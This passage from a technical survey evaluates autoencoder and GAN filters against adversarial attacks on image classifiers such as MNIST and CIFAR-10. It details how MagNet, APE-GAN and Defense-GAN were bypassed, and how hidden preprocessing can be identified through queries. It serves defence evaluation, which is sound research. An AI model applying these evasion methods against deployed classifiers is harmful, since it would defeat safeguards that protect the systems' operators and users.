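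The ordinary CW attack keeps the Euclidean length of the perturbation small, which favours slight changes to many pixels. Lu and colleagues used an elastic-net attack, which adds β times the ℓ1 distance to the quantity it minimises. After each gradient step, it resets any pixel that has moved by β or less to its original value and moves the other changed pixels back by β, leaving a few large changes.

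On 1,000 correctly classified MNIST digits, CW images got past the default MagNet at most 10% of the time, whatever confidence margin the attacker chose, while elastic-net images got past it 90.2% of the time. Lu and colleagues then tried to strengthen MagNet, with advice from Meng, by adding the two classifier-based detectors that Meng and Chen had used only on CIFAR-10 and widening the autoencoders from 3 filters per layer to 256.

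| Version of MagNet | Accuracy on clean digits | Best success rate of the elastic-net attack |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 99.13% | 90.2% |
| Two extra detectors | 97.75% | 55.6% |
| 256 filters per layer | 99.24% | 94.3% |
| Both changes | 97.55% | 66.3% |

The extra detectors helped most, but they lowered accuracy on clean digits by more than a percentage point and still let over half the attacked images through. The wider autoencoders improved MagNet's defense against CW but didn't help against the elastic-net attack.

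The success rates peak at a moderate confidence margin of about 15. With a small margin, the attacked image is close to a clean one and the reformer usually repairs it. With a large margin, the image is so distorted that a detector rejects it. In between, the reformer fails to repair the image and the detectors fail to reject it. Meng and Chen saw the same gap on CIFAR-10 but not on MNIST, where they thought the classifier was strong enough to close it.

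There are two reasons for caution about these figures. Lu and colleagues could not reproduce MagNet's original results and had to train their own version, which may have been weaker. The elastic-net images were also more distorted, with a mean Euclidean length of 2.80 against 1.48 for the CW images that succeeded. That is more than the 2.25 that Carlini and Wagner needed, although their attack had the harder task of producing a chosen label. Not knowing about the filter therefore seems to have cost the attacker some extra distortion. (Lu and colleagues also give ℓ1 lengths, but for the elastic-net images these are smaller than the Euclidean lengths, which is impossible if both are on the same scale.)

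A likely reason for the result is that a small convolutional autoencoder blurs faint noise into the background but preserves a strong change to a few neighbouring pixels because it resembles part of a pen stroke. Whatever the cause, a blind test with several attacks can miss a weakness if the attacks all make similar changes.

Researchers have continued to use MagNet despite these results, and not only in the 2026 comparison by Morimoto and colleagues. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes it as effective in both settings its designers claimed, and its entry on MagNet mentions neither attack. *TopoReformer* (2025), however, warns that small ℓ1 perturbations can bypass it. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) uses MagNet's reconstruction-error detector as a baseline, with a threshold that rejects 15% of clean images. That is 150 times the rate Meng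 and Chen allowed, so this detector is much stricter than the original.

### APE-GAN: a filter trained on FGSM images

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, trains two networks against each other. A generator produces images, usually from random numbers, and learns to fool a discriminator, which learns to tell generated images from real ones. *APE-GAN* (Shen, Jin and colleagues, 2017) instead gives the generator an attacked image and trains it to return the clean one.

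APE-GAN's generator shrinks the image and enlarges it again, much like a convolutional autoencoder. Its loss is 0.7 times the mean squared error against the clean original plus 0.3 times a term that rewards fooling the discriminator. The training inputs for MNIST were FGSM images at ε = 0.3. APE-GAN is thus close to the Purdue DAE, with an added loss term that pushes the output to look like a real digit.

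Shen and colleagues then filtered images from several attacks on the bare classifier:

| Attack on the classifier alone | Error rate, no filter | Error rate, with APE-GAN |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.3 | 96.3% | 2.8% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.4 | 98.0% | 21.0% |
| DeepFool | 97.1% | 2.2% |
| CW, Euclidean distance | 100.0% | 1.5% |
| CW, fewest pixels changed | 100.0% | 27.0% |
| JSMA | 97.8% | 38.6% |

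JSMA, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, changes one or a few of the most influential pixels at a time until the label flips. APE-GAN did worst against JSMA and the version of CW that changes as few pixels as possible. Both concentrate the perturbation in a few pixels, as the elastic-net attack does, while FGSM spreads it across the image. The filter also did much worse at ε = 0.4, just above the strength it had trained on. The results of even these blind tests suggest that the filter had learned to undo particular kinds of change.

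Shen and colleagues call their attacks white-box, but the attacker knows only the classifier, not the generator. They published their code and invited others to break APE-GAN. Carlini and Wagner did so in the same short paper as their attack on MagNet. They made one change to the CW attack, computing the classifier's scores on the generator's output, G(x′), instead of on x′. The generator is differentiable, so they needed no surrogates or approximate gradients.

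The attack produced the chosen wrong label on every image. On MNIST, APE-GAN raised the mean distortion the attack needed by only 6%, from 2.04 to 2.17. The increase was larger on CIFAR-10, from 0.43 to 0.72.

Carlini and Wagner also found that the generator moved the attacked images further from the original digits, raising the mean distance from 4.3 to 5.8. They do not say how they scaled these distances, which do not match the distortions above, but the increase is clear. Faint lines in the attacked images became bolder after reconstruction.

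The rise from 4.3 to 5.8, about a third, is direct evidence of the magnification that could only be inferred for the Purdue DAE.

### Defense-GAN: searching for the nearest generated image

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, used a GAN in its standard form, with a generator G that turns a short list of random numbers z into an image. They trained it on clean digits. To filter an image x, Defense-GAN looks for

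z* = the z that minimises ‖G(z) − x‖²

and passes G(z*) to the classifier. There is no encoder to compute z* directly. The filter starts from ten random values of z, takes 200 steps of gradient descent from each and keeps the best result. The classifier therefore only ever sees images that the generator can make, and the perturbation should be lost if the generator cannot reproduce it.

On MNIST, increasing the number of search steps from 400 to 1,600 raised accuracy on clean digits from 98.7% to 99.6%, but lowered it under a surrogate FGSM attack from 93.3% to 90.8%. Accuracy under attack fell because, with a longer search, the generator begins to reproduce the perturbation as well. The number of starting points matters even more, because with one start and 100 steps the filtered system classified only 70% of clean digits correctly.

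Samangouei and colleagues tested an attacker who knew the defence, including the random starting values. With the filter, the four classifiers they tried kept between 95.6% and 98.9% accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.3, and between 91.6% and 98.9% under CW. They credited the search loop, because an attacker who wants a gradient has to "unroll" it and apply the chain rule through all 200 steps, which they considered prohibitively hard.

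Their own results contain a warning sign. They also ran FGSM from surrogate classifiers, with the same ε and the same filter settings:

| Target classifier | No attack | FGSM from a surrogate | FGSM with full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99.7% | 91.4% to 93.1% | 98.8% |
| B | 96.2% | 88.4% to 90.6% | 95.6% |
| C | 99.6% | 92.2% to 93.6% | 98.9% |
| D | 99.2% | 91.6% to 92.7% | 98.0% |

For every classifier, the attack computed on a surrogate did more damage than the attack with full knowledge. An attacker with full knowledge could also have used the surrogate's perturbations, so the full-knowledge attack must have missed perturbations that worked. This is a symptom of gradient masking. Another symptom is that the CW attack failed on more than nine images in ten even though it has no distortion limit, but this was a light version of CW, with 100 steps and a single fixed value of c.

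Athalye and colleagues took the defence apart in two stages. They first supposed that the search was perfect and always found the nearest generated image. The filter would then leave the generator's own images unchanged, so the attacker can look directly for a z whose image G(z) is close to the original digit but has the wrong label:

minimise ‖G(z) − x‖² + c · (loss that rewards a wrong label on G(z))

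The attack succeeded on every image, with 1.46 times the distortion needed without a defence. The generator can therefore output adversarial images, which contradicts the idea behind all three defences that moving an image back to the region of clean data makes it safe.

These images did not fool the real Defense-GAN. Even when the generator can make an input image exactly, Defense-GAN's search usually ends at a slightly different one, and that small change was enough to make the image no longer adversarial.

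In the second stage, they attacked the actual filter with the identity version of BPDA, which left 55% accuracy. The distortion was 0.0051 by their measure, the Euclidean length divided by the number of pixels, or about 4.0 in the units used above. They counted Defense-GAN as only partially broken. The identity approximates the filter poorly here, as it did for filter A, because the search discards much of what the attacker adds.

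In a later version of *The Robust Manifold Defense*, Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017) reported a stronger attack on Defense-GAN. It again searched over z, but allowed for the filter's imprecision. At each step it added random noise of a fixed size to G(z) and averaged the loss over that noise, which is a use of EOT. The resulting image has to keep its wrong label when changed slightly, so it survives the shift that the filter's search introduces. Accuracy on ordinary test digits fell to 3% under the distortion limit and filter settings that Athalye and colleagues had used, and to 5% with Defense-GAN's original settings.

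The 55% figure was still in use in 2022, when *Adversarially Robust Classification by Conditional Generative Model Inversion* compared its own generator-based defence with Defense-GAN under BPDA. The paper cited a 45-point loss for Defense-GAN on MNIST and found a 59-point loss on Fashion-MNIST. The new defence did much better than Defense-GAN in that comparison, but adversarial training, which trains the classifier itself on attacked images, beat the new defence under both FGSM and PGD.

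Samangouei and colleagues also proposed using the final search error, ‖G(z*) − x‖², to detect attacks, much as MagNet does. This worked well for large FGSM perturbations and poorly for small ones. Images of the kind Athalye and colleagues and Jalal and colleagues construct should be even harder to detect, because the generator can reproduce them almost exactly, so their error would be close to that of a clean digit. Carlini and Wagner's attack on MagNet had already shown that an attacker can account for a detector based on reconstruction error by adding a term to the loss.

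### The extra distortion that remains

None of these defences kept its reported accuracy, but each made the attacker change the image somewhat more than the undefended classifier did.

| Defence | Dataset | Mean distortion, bare classifier | Mean distortion, with defence | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MagNet, weights unknown | MNIST | 1.64 | 2.25 | 37% |
| MagNet, weights unknown | CIFAR-10 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 50% |
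| APE-GAN | MNIST | 2.04 | 2.17 | 6% |
| APE-GAN | CIFAR-10 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 67% |
| Defense-GAN, perfect search | MNIST | 1.45 | about 2.1 | 46% |

The rows use different classifiers, and the Defense-GAN attack could produce any wrong label while the other attacks had to produce a chosen one, so only the increases are comparable. Carlini and Wagner report an increase of about 30% for all the defences in their paper, but the increase for APE-GAN on MNIST is much smaller.

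These increases are better for filters than the 2014 results, in which Gu and Rigazio's autoencoders cut the distortion an attacker needed by 41% to 60%. Training data may again be part of the reason, since MagNet and Defense-GAN trained only on clean images, while the 2014 autoencoders trained on attacked ones. APE-GAN also trained on attacked images and gained least on MNIST, but it gained most on CIFAR-10, so the pattern is not reliable.

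The true gains are probably smaller than the table suggests. Carlini and Wagner did not tune their MagNet attack and said that doing so would lower the distortion. Their attacker also had to fool 32 surrogates, whereas an attacker with the real weights could target the actual filter. The gain from the real Defense-GAN is harder to estimate. Jalal and colleagues broke it at a distortion limit of about 4.0, nearly three times the mean distortion needed against the bare classifier, but they do not report the smallest distortion that would work.

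Whether an increase of this size matters depends on the attacker's budget. A distortion of 2.25 spread evenly over an MNIST image changes each pixel by about 20 grey levels out of 255, against 15 for a distortion of 1.64. FGSM at ε = 0.3 can change every pixel by 76. At that budget, Samangouei and colleagues tested a MagNet-style reformer of their own design against an attacker who knew its weights. The four classifiers they tested were between 8% and 19% accurate with the reformer, and between 2% and 33% accurate without any defence. The reformer raised accuracy by about 6 points for two of the classifiers and lowered it by 3 and 17 points for the other two.

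## Whether the filter can be kept secret or changed at random

A filter that fails against an adaptive attacker could still be useful if most attackers don't know about it. Some researchers have assumed this and tested their filters against such attackers. Others accept that attackers will know the available filters, and hide which one is in use.

### Reasons for testing against a blind attacker

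In 2018, Sahay and colleagues left out the attacker who knows both the trained classifier and the defence, because they thought it "highly unlikely" that anyone would have so much information. They considered an attacker who has only the training data the most realistic. In their 2019 letter, they accepted that an attacker who knows the filter can get round it, but argued that the case where the attacker doesn't know it is equally important. Their reason was that software now updates quickly, so a defender can replace the filter at any moment and make the attacker's knowledge of the old one out of date.

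Attackers can update too, of course. The letter ends by predicting that each side would keep adapting to the other.

The blind test is also an easy first check. Carlini and Wagner used it this way in 2017, when they re-examined ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. A method that fails against an attacker who is unaware of it will also fail against one who knows about it, so there is no need to test it further. Six of the ten methods were significantly less effective in this test than their designers had believed.

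### Reasons against relying on it

Carlini and Wagner next considered the perfect-knowledge attacker, who has the detector's weights. They saw reason to test the limited-knowledge attacker, who has to train a copy, only if the blind attack had failed and the perfect-knowledge attack had succeeded. If the blind attack works, the better-informed attacker can reuse it. If the perfect-knowledge attack fails, an attacker who knows less should fail too. The second inference holds for the best possible attacks but not always for real ones. Against Defense-GAN, for instance, FGSM examples made on a surrogate model were more effective than those made with full knowledge.

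None of the ten methods withstood the perfect-knowledge attack. One was a very simple filter that blurred the image by averaging neighbouring pixels. It defended against many low-confidence CW images made without knowledge of the blurring. When Carlini and Wagner treated the blur as an extra layer of the network and attacked the two together, the distortion they needed did not increase.

Some researchers later cited resistance to an "oblivious" attacker, one who does not know a defence is in place, as a standard their defences met. Athalye and Carlini replied in 2018 that Carlini and Wagner had defined this attacker in 2017 only to show that some defences fail against even an extremely weak opponent. They wrote that many published defences already passed this test, and that any serious attacker would consider that a defence might be in place. Even an attacker without access to the weights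 may know what kind of defence is in use. In 2019 Carlini and colleagues called the test an "absolute bare-minimum" and asked researchers to stop citing the 2017 paper to justify it.

Cryptographers faced a similar question long ago. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should not depend on secrecy and should be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. The modern form of Kerckhoffs's principle is that a system should stay secure when everything about it except the key is public. A short key is much easier to guard than a whole design, which many people have to know, and it is easier to replace because the defender can't quickly invent a new design.

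Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning and allow a defender to keep a small secret only if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system.

The weights of an autoencoder filter seem to meet the first condition. On Fashion-MNIST, the 2021 DAE from the Purdue group took 300 seconds to train. But unlike a new cryptographic key, which has nothing in common with the old one, a new autoencoder trained on the same digits is likely to share many of the old one's weaknesses. Carlini and Wagner got past MagNet's filters without access to their weights, using perturbations made for 32 surrogate autoencoders. A software update that only retrains the filter would therefore do little to stop such an attacker. An update that installs a different kind of filter might do more, at least until the attacker finds out about the change.

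### Finding out about a hidden filter

*Blind Pre-Processing* (2018) proposes using obfuscated logic to hide the layer that processes the input, and requiring a key to query it. The attacker may know everything about the classifier, but not this layer. According to the paper, approximating the hidden function is close to impossible.

An attacker without the key can still query the whole system, as any user can, and so can use label-only methods such as the Boundary Attack, which *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced.

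Ignorance of the preprocessing does make such attacks much less efficient. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, measured the cost on an ImageNet classifier. The table gives the average Euclidean distortion that HopSkipJump, a label-only attack like the Boundary Attack, needed to cause an error:

| What happens to the image before classification | Attacker ignores it | Attacker allows for it |
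|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.6 | – |
| Shrinking from 1024 to 224 pixels a side | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| Rounding to 16 levels | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG compression, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| Compression by a neural network | 25.1 | 15.8 |
| SwinIR, a trained denoiser | 24.4 | 10.5 |

Attackers who ignored the preprocessing wasted queries on changes that it erased, and more queries did not make up for this. Attackers who allowed for rounding or JPEG compression needed less distortion than they would have with no preprocessing. Attackers who allowed for the two neural-network preprocessors did better than those who ignored them, but still needed more distortion than with no preprocessing. This may be partly because the informed attack assumes that processing an image twice has the same effect as processing it once, which is true of rounding but not of a trained denoiser.

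Sitawarin and colleagues also found a way to identify the preprocessing by guessing and checking. The attacker first uses about 40 queries to find two images that differ by one grey level in one pixel but get different labels. The pair sits on a decision boundary, so almost any further change is likely to push both images to the same side.

The attacker then guesses the preprocessing, for example "shrink to 224 pixels with bilinear interpolation", and alters both images in a way that this operation would erase. If the guess is right, the classifier receives the same inputs as before and neither label changes. If the guess is wrong, the alteration reaches the classifier and at least one label will probably change.

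On public models hosted by Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, this took an average of 49 queries for the common ways of resizing an image, 52 for cropping and 70 for the JPEG quality setting. Searching every size from 200 to 800 pixels took 632 queries. These are few compared with the thousands of queries that the attack itself uses, and the attacker needs to make them only once for any number of images.

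The method needs a list of candidate filters, which won't include a privately trained autoencoder. Sitawarin and colleagues did not try to extract such a filter. An attacker could probably use the same check to confirm that a system runs a particular published filter, because a filter with a narrow code ignores many changes to its input. For an unpublished filter, the attacker would have to train surrogates, as Carlini and Wagner did against MagNet.

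Secret changes also give partial protection outside image classification. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) studies Magika, whose model reads only selected bytes of each file. Attacks built on the public version transfer much less well when the defender secretly changes which bytes the model reads, but nearly all of them succeed once the attacker makes larger changes than those used in training.

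### Choosing a filter at random

By 2021 the Purdue group had changed its assumptions. Mahfuz and colleagues thought it reasonable to expect that an attacker would guess the defence, and they assumed the attacker knew the weights of every network. They proposed that the defender keep several filters and choose at random at test time among them and the option of using no filter. The attacker knows all the options but not which one the defender will use on the next image.

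Changing the filter at random is compatible with Kerckhoffs's principle. Carlini and colleagues accept a defence that draws fresh random numbers for each input, provided the attacker may know their distribution. In 2017, MagNet drew one of several autoencoders at random, but it also relied on keeping their weights secret.

Mahfuz and colleagues measure the benefit with a quantity that they call replacement-induced robustness. For an attack designed to defeat defence d, when the defender uses defence e instead, it is

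r = 100 × (s(d) − s(d | e)) / s(d)

Here s(d) is the number of points by which the attack lowers accuracy when d is in use, and s(d | e) is the number by which the same attack lowers it when e is in use. A value of 100 means the attack does not lower accuracy with e, 0 means it lowers accuracy equally with d and e, and a negative value means it lowers accuracy more with e.

The CW attack adapted to the MNIST DAE lowers accuracy from 98.16% to 1.42% when the DAE is in use, so s(d) is 96.74. The same images lower accuracy from 96.54% to 75.96% when the cascade is in use, so s(d | e) is 20.58. The replacement-induced robustness is 100 × (96.74 − 20.58) / 96.74, or 78.73%. If the defender uses no filter, the attack lowers accuracy by only 0.01 points, and the replacement-induced robustness is 99.99%.

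High values like these are less informative than they look. The ordinary CW attack reduces the bare classifier to 1.08% accuracy, yet the classifier scores 99.54% on this measure because the attack's images rarely survive the cascade. The high scores mainly reflect that CW images stop just past a boundary and seldom transfer, which is true for almost any target.

It also leaves out an attacker who targets only one of the options. In the four-pixel example, a perturbation made for the bare classifier raises the score of filter B, and a perturbation made for filter B raises the score of the bare classifier, so replacement-induced robustness is 100% in both directions. But if the defender chooses between the two by coin toss, an attacker who targets filter B succeeds half the time once ε exceeds 0.033, although the bare classifier alone would be safe up to 0.05.

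Between 0.05 and 0.10, the coin toss is right half the time and the bare classifier is never right. Filter A alone does better than both because it is right every time up to 0.10.

An attacker can try to fool both options at once by averaging their gradients, as Mahfuz and colleagues did in their joint attacks. In the example, the average of (3, −1, 1, −3) and (−2, 4, −4, 2) is (½, 1½, −1½, −½). This gives the perturbation ε·(−1, −1, 1, 1), which lowers both scores by 4ε and defeats both options when ε is above 0.10.

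### The 80.8% figure on Fashion-MNIST

Mahfuz and colleagues ran joint attacks only on Fashion-MNIST. Their most favourable result came from a choice between no filter and the compression autoencoder. Average accuracy under a joint CW attack was 80.8%, compared with less than 9% when either option was used alone against an attack adapted to it. Training everything needed took 118 seconds.

The paper also reports very different results for a joint DeepFool attack on the same options. The table shows average accuracy when each option is equally likely. In the last column, the attacker ignores all the filters and uses CW images made for the bare classifier.

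| Options | Joint CW | Joint DeepFool | CW on the bare classifier only |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, compression autoencoder | 80.8% | 51.7% | 46.9% |
| No filter, DAE | 46.9% | 8.8% | 44.2% |
| All five options | 79.8% | 28.0% | 69.7% |

Accuracy under any one attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy, so the lowest figure in each row is the one to use. For the first pair it is 46.9%, which is 34 points below the headline figure. DeepFool leaves 31.23% accuracy without a filter and 72.25% with the compression autoencoder, so it also lowers accuracy far more than the joint CW attack does.

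The gap suggests that the joint CW attack was badly optimised. CW has no limit on the size of the change, so it should nearly always find an image that fools both options. Against the cascade and the compression autoencoder, the joint attack left about 10% accuracy on each. Against the headline pair, it left accuracy only nine points below the 89.4% on clean images. It also did worse than the blind attack, which targeted only one of the two options. Mahfuz and colleagues instead took the high accuracy as evidence that attacking several defences at once weakens the attack.

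They do not report what went wrong, but there are some likely causes. A network with much larger gradients than the others dominates the average. The attack also uses a single constant c to balance distortion against success, and one value may not suit networks whose losses have different scales. The attack may also have stopped too early, since Mahfuz and colleagues allowed five search steps for c and at most 400 iterations, while Carlini and Wagner's attack on MagNet ran for 10,000.

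Carlini and Wagner had run into a similar problem with one of the ten detectors, which switches off units of the network at random and rejects images for which the output varies too much. Their first adaptive attack mostly failed because no single value of c suited its objective. The attack worked once they averaged the CW loss over several sampled versions of the random network.

An attacker whose image fools only one option can also try again. If the system picks one of two options with equal probability each time, that image has a 7/8 chance of getting through at least once in three attempts.

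CW and DeepFool were run without a distortion limit, so their results can't show how much a random choice adds. Mahfuz and colleagues' PGD results are more useful because PGD was run with a limit. On Fashion-MNIST, PGD images made for the bare classifier leave 55.85% accuracy without a filter and 86.84% with the compression autoencoder. An even random choice between the two therefore keeps at most 71.3%. Always using the compression autoencoder keeps 77.46% under the attack adapted to it, so sometimes using no filter seems to make the system worse.

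On MNIST, choosing at random whether to apply the DAE does worse than never using it. On PGD images made for the classifier with the DAE, accuracy is 53.46% with the DAE and 98.62% without it, so choosing between the two with equal probability gives an average of 76.0%. The classifier without the DAE keeps 97.42% accuracy under an attack made for it.

The joint PGD results on Fashion-MNIST can't refine these estimates because some rows are probably mislabelled. The bare classifier keeps 90.42% accuracy under a joint attack labelled as targeting it and two filters, but only 77.17% under one labelled as targeting two filters but not the classifier.

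### Random preprocessing in general

Some evidence favours randomness. The detector that switches off units at random was the strongest of the ten that Carlini and Wagner studied. They needed nearly five times as much distortion to evade it on CIFAR-10, although the changes were still too small to see. They called randomisation the most promising direction for future work.

Later results for random preprocessing have been less encouraging. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022), Gao, Shumailov and colleagues re-ran attacks on five random defences that other researchers had broken with EOT. They attacked without EOT, using a single random draw per step, and adjusted the number and size of the steps. The attacks still succeeded on 96.1% to 100% of images. Against a defence that resizes and pads images at random, the attack used 200 gradient calculations, compared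 with 30,000 in the original.

Each step of PGD uses a new random draw, so the attack averages over the draws as it goes. EOT helped only against stronger randomness, such as heavy Gaussian noise. The Purdue proposal has very little randomness by this standard. An attacker can compute the exact average over its five known options without sampling.

Gao and colleagues also found a conflict between accuracy and protection. Random changes to an image lower the classifier's accuracy, so the defender usually trains it on randomly changed images until it learns to ignore the changes. But a classifier that fully ignores them gives the same answers as one with no random step, and is just as easy to attack.

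They illustrate this with a toy problem. Each input is a single number x, drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean +1 or −1, and the label is the sign of the mean. The undefended classifier reports the sign of x. The defence first adds a random number with mean 1, and the attacker may move x by up to ε. With ε = 0.5 and a variance of 1 for the random number, their formulas give:

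| System | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under attack | Share of correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Random shift, classifier unchanged | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Random shift, classifier retrained | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Retrained, majority vote over many draws | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

The random shift never improves robust accuracy as defined earlier (the third column). It does improve the measure of robustness that Gao and colleagues use (the last column), but only by adding errors that occur with or without an attacker, which leaves fewer correct answers for an attacker to change. This improvement shrinks as the classifier adapts to the shift.

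The same conflict appeared in their experiments on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with a defence that applies up to six random transformations. Retraining raised accuracy on clean images above 90%, but it also raised the attack's success rate to nearly 100%. Tramèr and colleagues concluded from their own attacks that randomness seldom helps a defence unless it has a principled role in the design.

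In a companion post, *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?* (2022), Gao and colleagues say they found no evidence that random preprocessing works against an attacker with full access. But they think it hinders an attacker who can make only a few queries, because the noise makes it hard to find images that reliably cross the boundary. Even then, the attacker may work out the set of possible transformations and average over them, unless the defender changes that set over time. This partly supports Sahay and colleagues' point about software updates, but only against attackers who don't have the weights and can't make many queries.

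## How much real robustness a filter can add on MNIST

A defender who can't keep the filter secret can instead train it against an attacker who has its weights. On MNIST, two filters trained this way kept roughly 90% accuracy or better under adaptive PGD at ε = 0.3, where the autoencoders in the earlier experiments kept very little. But rounding every pixel to black or white, with no training, gives about 75% accuracy at the same ε, so part of the gain probably comes from the simplicity of MNIST images.

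### Training the filter against an informed attacker

The Purdue group computed its attacked training images once, on a classifier without the filter. Adversarial training of a filter recomputes the attack throughout training, on the filtered system as it currently stands. The goal is

min over φ of the average over (x, y) of max over δ of J(θ, g_φ(x + δ), y)

where φ stands for the filter's weights, θ for the classifier's weights, and δ for any perturbation within the budget.

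In the inner step, PGD searches for the perturbation of each training digit that most raises the loss of the filtered system, with both sets of weights fixed. In the outer step, the trainer passes the attacked digits through the filter and the classifier and adjusts the filter weights φ to lower the loss. The gradient flows back through the classifier to the filter, but the classifier weights θ never change. PGD then attacks the next batch of digits using the updated filter.

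The outer step treats the perturbation as fixed, although the worst perturbation shifts as the weights change. Danskin's theorem from optimisation justifies this if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for neural networks, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on attacked images still fell steadily during training. They also found that the inner attack has to be strong, because classifiers trained on FGSM images with a large ε showed label leaking and had no resistance to PGD.

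### Two adversarially trained filters

In *Purifying Adversarial Perturbation with Adversarially Trained Auto-encoders*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2019) put such a filter in front of a convolutional classifier that labels 99.6% of clean digits correctly. They trained the filter against a PGD attack of 40 steps of 0.01 within ε = 0.3. The filter shrinks the image twice and then enlarges it twice. Its narrowest layer holds 1,568 numbers, twice as many as the image has pixels, so the filter's robustness can't come from a narrow code.

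The filter was tested against a blind attacker, an adaptive attacker, and a surrogate attacker. The surrogate attacker started from 150 held-out digits, queried the filtered system, and trained a substitute model on its outputs. The last column gives the accuracy of the classifier after adversarial training, with no filter. All figures are percentages.

| Attack | Bare classifier | Filter, blind | Filter, surrogate | Filter, adaptive | Adversarially trained classifier |
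|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6 | 99.1 | 99.1 | 99.1 | 99.5 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.3 | 41.1 | 96.5 | 96.8 | 96.9 | 98.0 |
| PGD, ε = 0.3 | 1.6 | 97.1 | 97.6 | 94.8 | 97.2 |
| CW | 0.0 | 96.6 | 97.3 | 82.7 | 93.0 |

The PGD attacker gained only 2.3 points by knowing about the filter. In the same adaptive test, accuracy was 1.3% with a denoiser trained on attacked images prepared in advance and 44.0% with Defense-GAN under BPDA.

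These figures are probably too high. Li and colleagues tested 1,000 digits, and their PGD attack used the same 40 steps as in training. More steps and random restarts lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' classifier by about four points. The CW row is even less reliable. Li and colleagues give no distortion limit for that attack, so an accuracy of 82.7% suggests that the search got stuck, as DeepFool probably did on Kim and colleagues' filter.

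*Towards Model-Agnostic Adversarial Defenses using Adversarially Trained Autoencoders* (Vaishnavi, Eykholt and colleagues, 2019) tested a similar filter, called AAA, much harder. The PGD attack took 100 steps from each of 50 random starts, and a digit counted as correct only if the system classified all 50 attacked versions correctly. The paper compared three training losses: the classification loss, the squared error between the filter's output and the clean digit, and a weighted sum of the two. The filter was trained with convolutional classifiers, then tested both with one of those and with a fully connected classifier not used in training.

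| Defence | Training classifier, clean | Training classifier, PGD | Unseen classifier, clean | Unseen classifier, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.24% | 0% | 98.00% | 0% |
| Adversarial training of each classifier | 99.10% | 88.81% | 93.32% | 71.76% |
| Filter, classification loss | 99.08% | 90.44% | 28.75% | 11.85% |
| Filter, reconstruction loss | 99.17% | 89.20% | 98.21% | 82.17% |
| Filter, both losses | 99.15% | 91.13% | 98.12% | 85.33% |

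The filter trained only on the classification loss works well with its own classifier but hardly at all with another one. Its output images are unrecognisable to a human. The filter has probably taken over part of the classification, producing patterns that lead its own classifier to the right answer. Adding the reconstruction loss forces the output to look like a digit, which any digit classifier can recognise.

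Li and colleagues' filter transferred better to other classifiers, although they too trained on the classification loss alone for MNIST. Accuracy under adaptive PGD was between 88.2% and 90.9% with three convolutional classifiers not used in training. With a fully connected classifier it was 71.8%, and clean accuracy also fell, to 79.7%. Training the filter with three classifiers at once raised the fully connected classifier's accuracy under PGD to 85.4%. The two papers used different filters and classifiers, and neither explains why one filter transferred so much better than the other.

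### Why low reconstruction error is not enough

In the AAA experiment on MNIST, the filter trained only on reconstruction did almost as well as the others. Vaishnavi and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the dataset. On Fashion-MNIST, at ε = 0.2, the reconstruction-only filter had 21.87% accuracy under adaptive PGD, while the filter trained on the classification loss had 68.29%.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove in *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness* that there is a set of images, an autoencoder and a classifier for which the autoencoder reconstructs clean images perfectly and attacked images almost perfectly, yet the classifier behind it still fails on the attacked images.

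The proof constructs an example from a finite set of images, each at least 2ε from every other, and an autoencoder that returns its input unchanged. The reconstruction error is zero on clean images and at most ε² on attacked ones, which is tiny if ε is small. The classifier is almost certain of the correct label at each of these images, but gives that label almost no probability anywhere else within a distance of ε. The images are far enough apart that these requirements never conflict, and every attack succeeds.

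A trained classifier is unlikely to be this brittle, and an autoencoder that leaves its input unchanged doesn't filter it. The proposition shows only that low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee robustness.

Real filters may be closer to this case than the construction suggests, though. The 2018 Purdue filter had a mean squared error of 0.0049 per pixel, which over 784 pixels corresponds to a Euclidean length of √(784 × 0.0049), or about 1.96. Carlini and Wagner needed a mean distortion of only 1.64 to produce a wrong label of their choice on an undefended MNIST classifier. The two classifiers differ, but an error of this size is large enough to change a label if it points in the wrong direction, and squared error doesn't measure direction.

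Liu and colleagues propose training the filter's encoder so that the code of an attacked image stays close to the code of the clean image and far from the codes of other images. They prove that this limits the damage an attack can do, provided the classifier's loss can't change too fast as the code changes. The brittle classifier in their proposition violates that condition.

Their experiments put several filters in front of a large frozen image model and attacked the whole pipeline with 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 1.19% with no filter, 4.95% with a filter trained to reconstruct clean images, 7.73% with one trained to reconstruct attacked images, and 40.31% with theirs. The last figure should be treated with caution because their system scored 66.05% under AutoAttack, a standard combination of several complementary attacks, and a stronger test should not give a much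 higher score. On CIFAR-100, their filter beats the one trained on attacked images under PGD (56.59% to 47.86%) but loses to it under AutoAttack (18.25% to 23.54%).

### Training the classifier itself

The obvious alternative is adversarial training, which applies the same two-step training to the classifier without a filter, as Mądry and colleagues did in 2017. Both filter papers compared the two methods on MNIST at ε = 0.3, with opposite results. Under Li and colleagues' PGD attack, adversarial training reached 97.2% accuracy and the filter 94.8%. Under the harder attack of Vaishnavi and colleagues, adversarial training reached 88.81% and the filter 91.13%. Gaps of two or three points could easily come from differences in training or in how well the attack suits each system.

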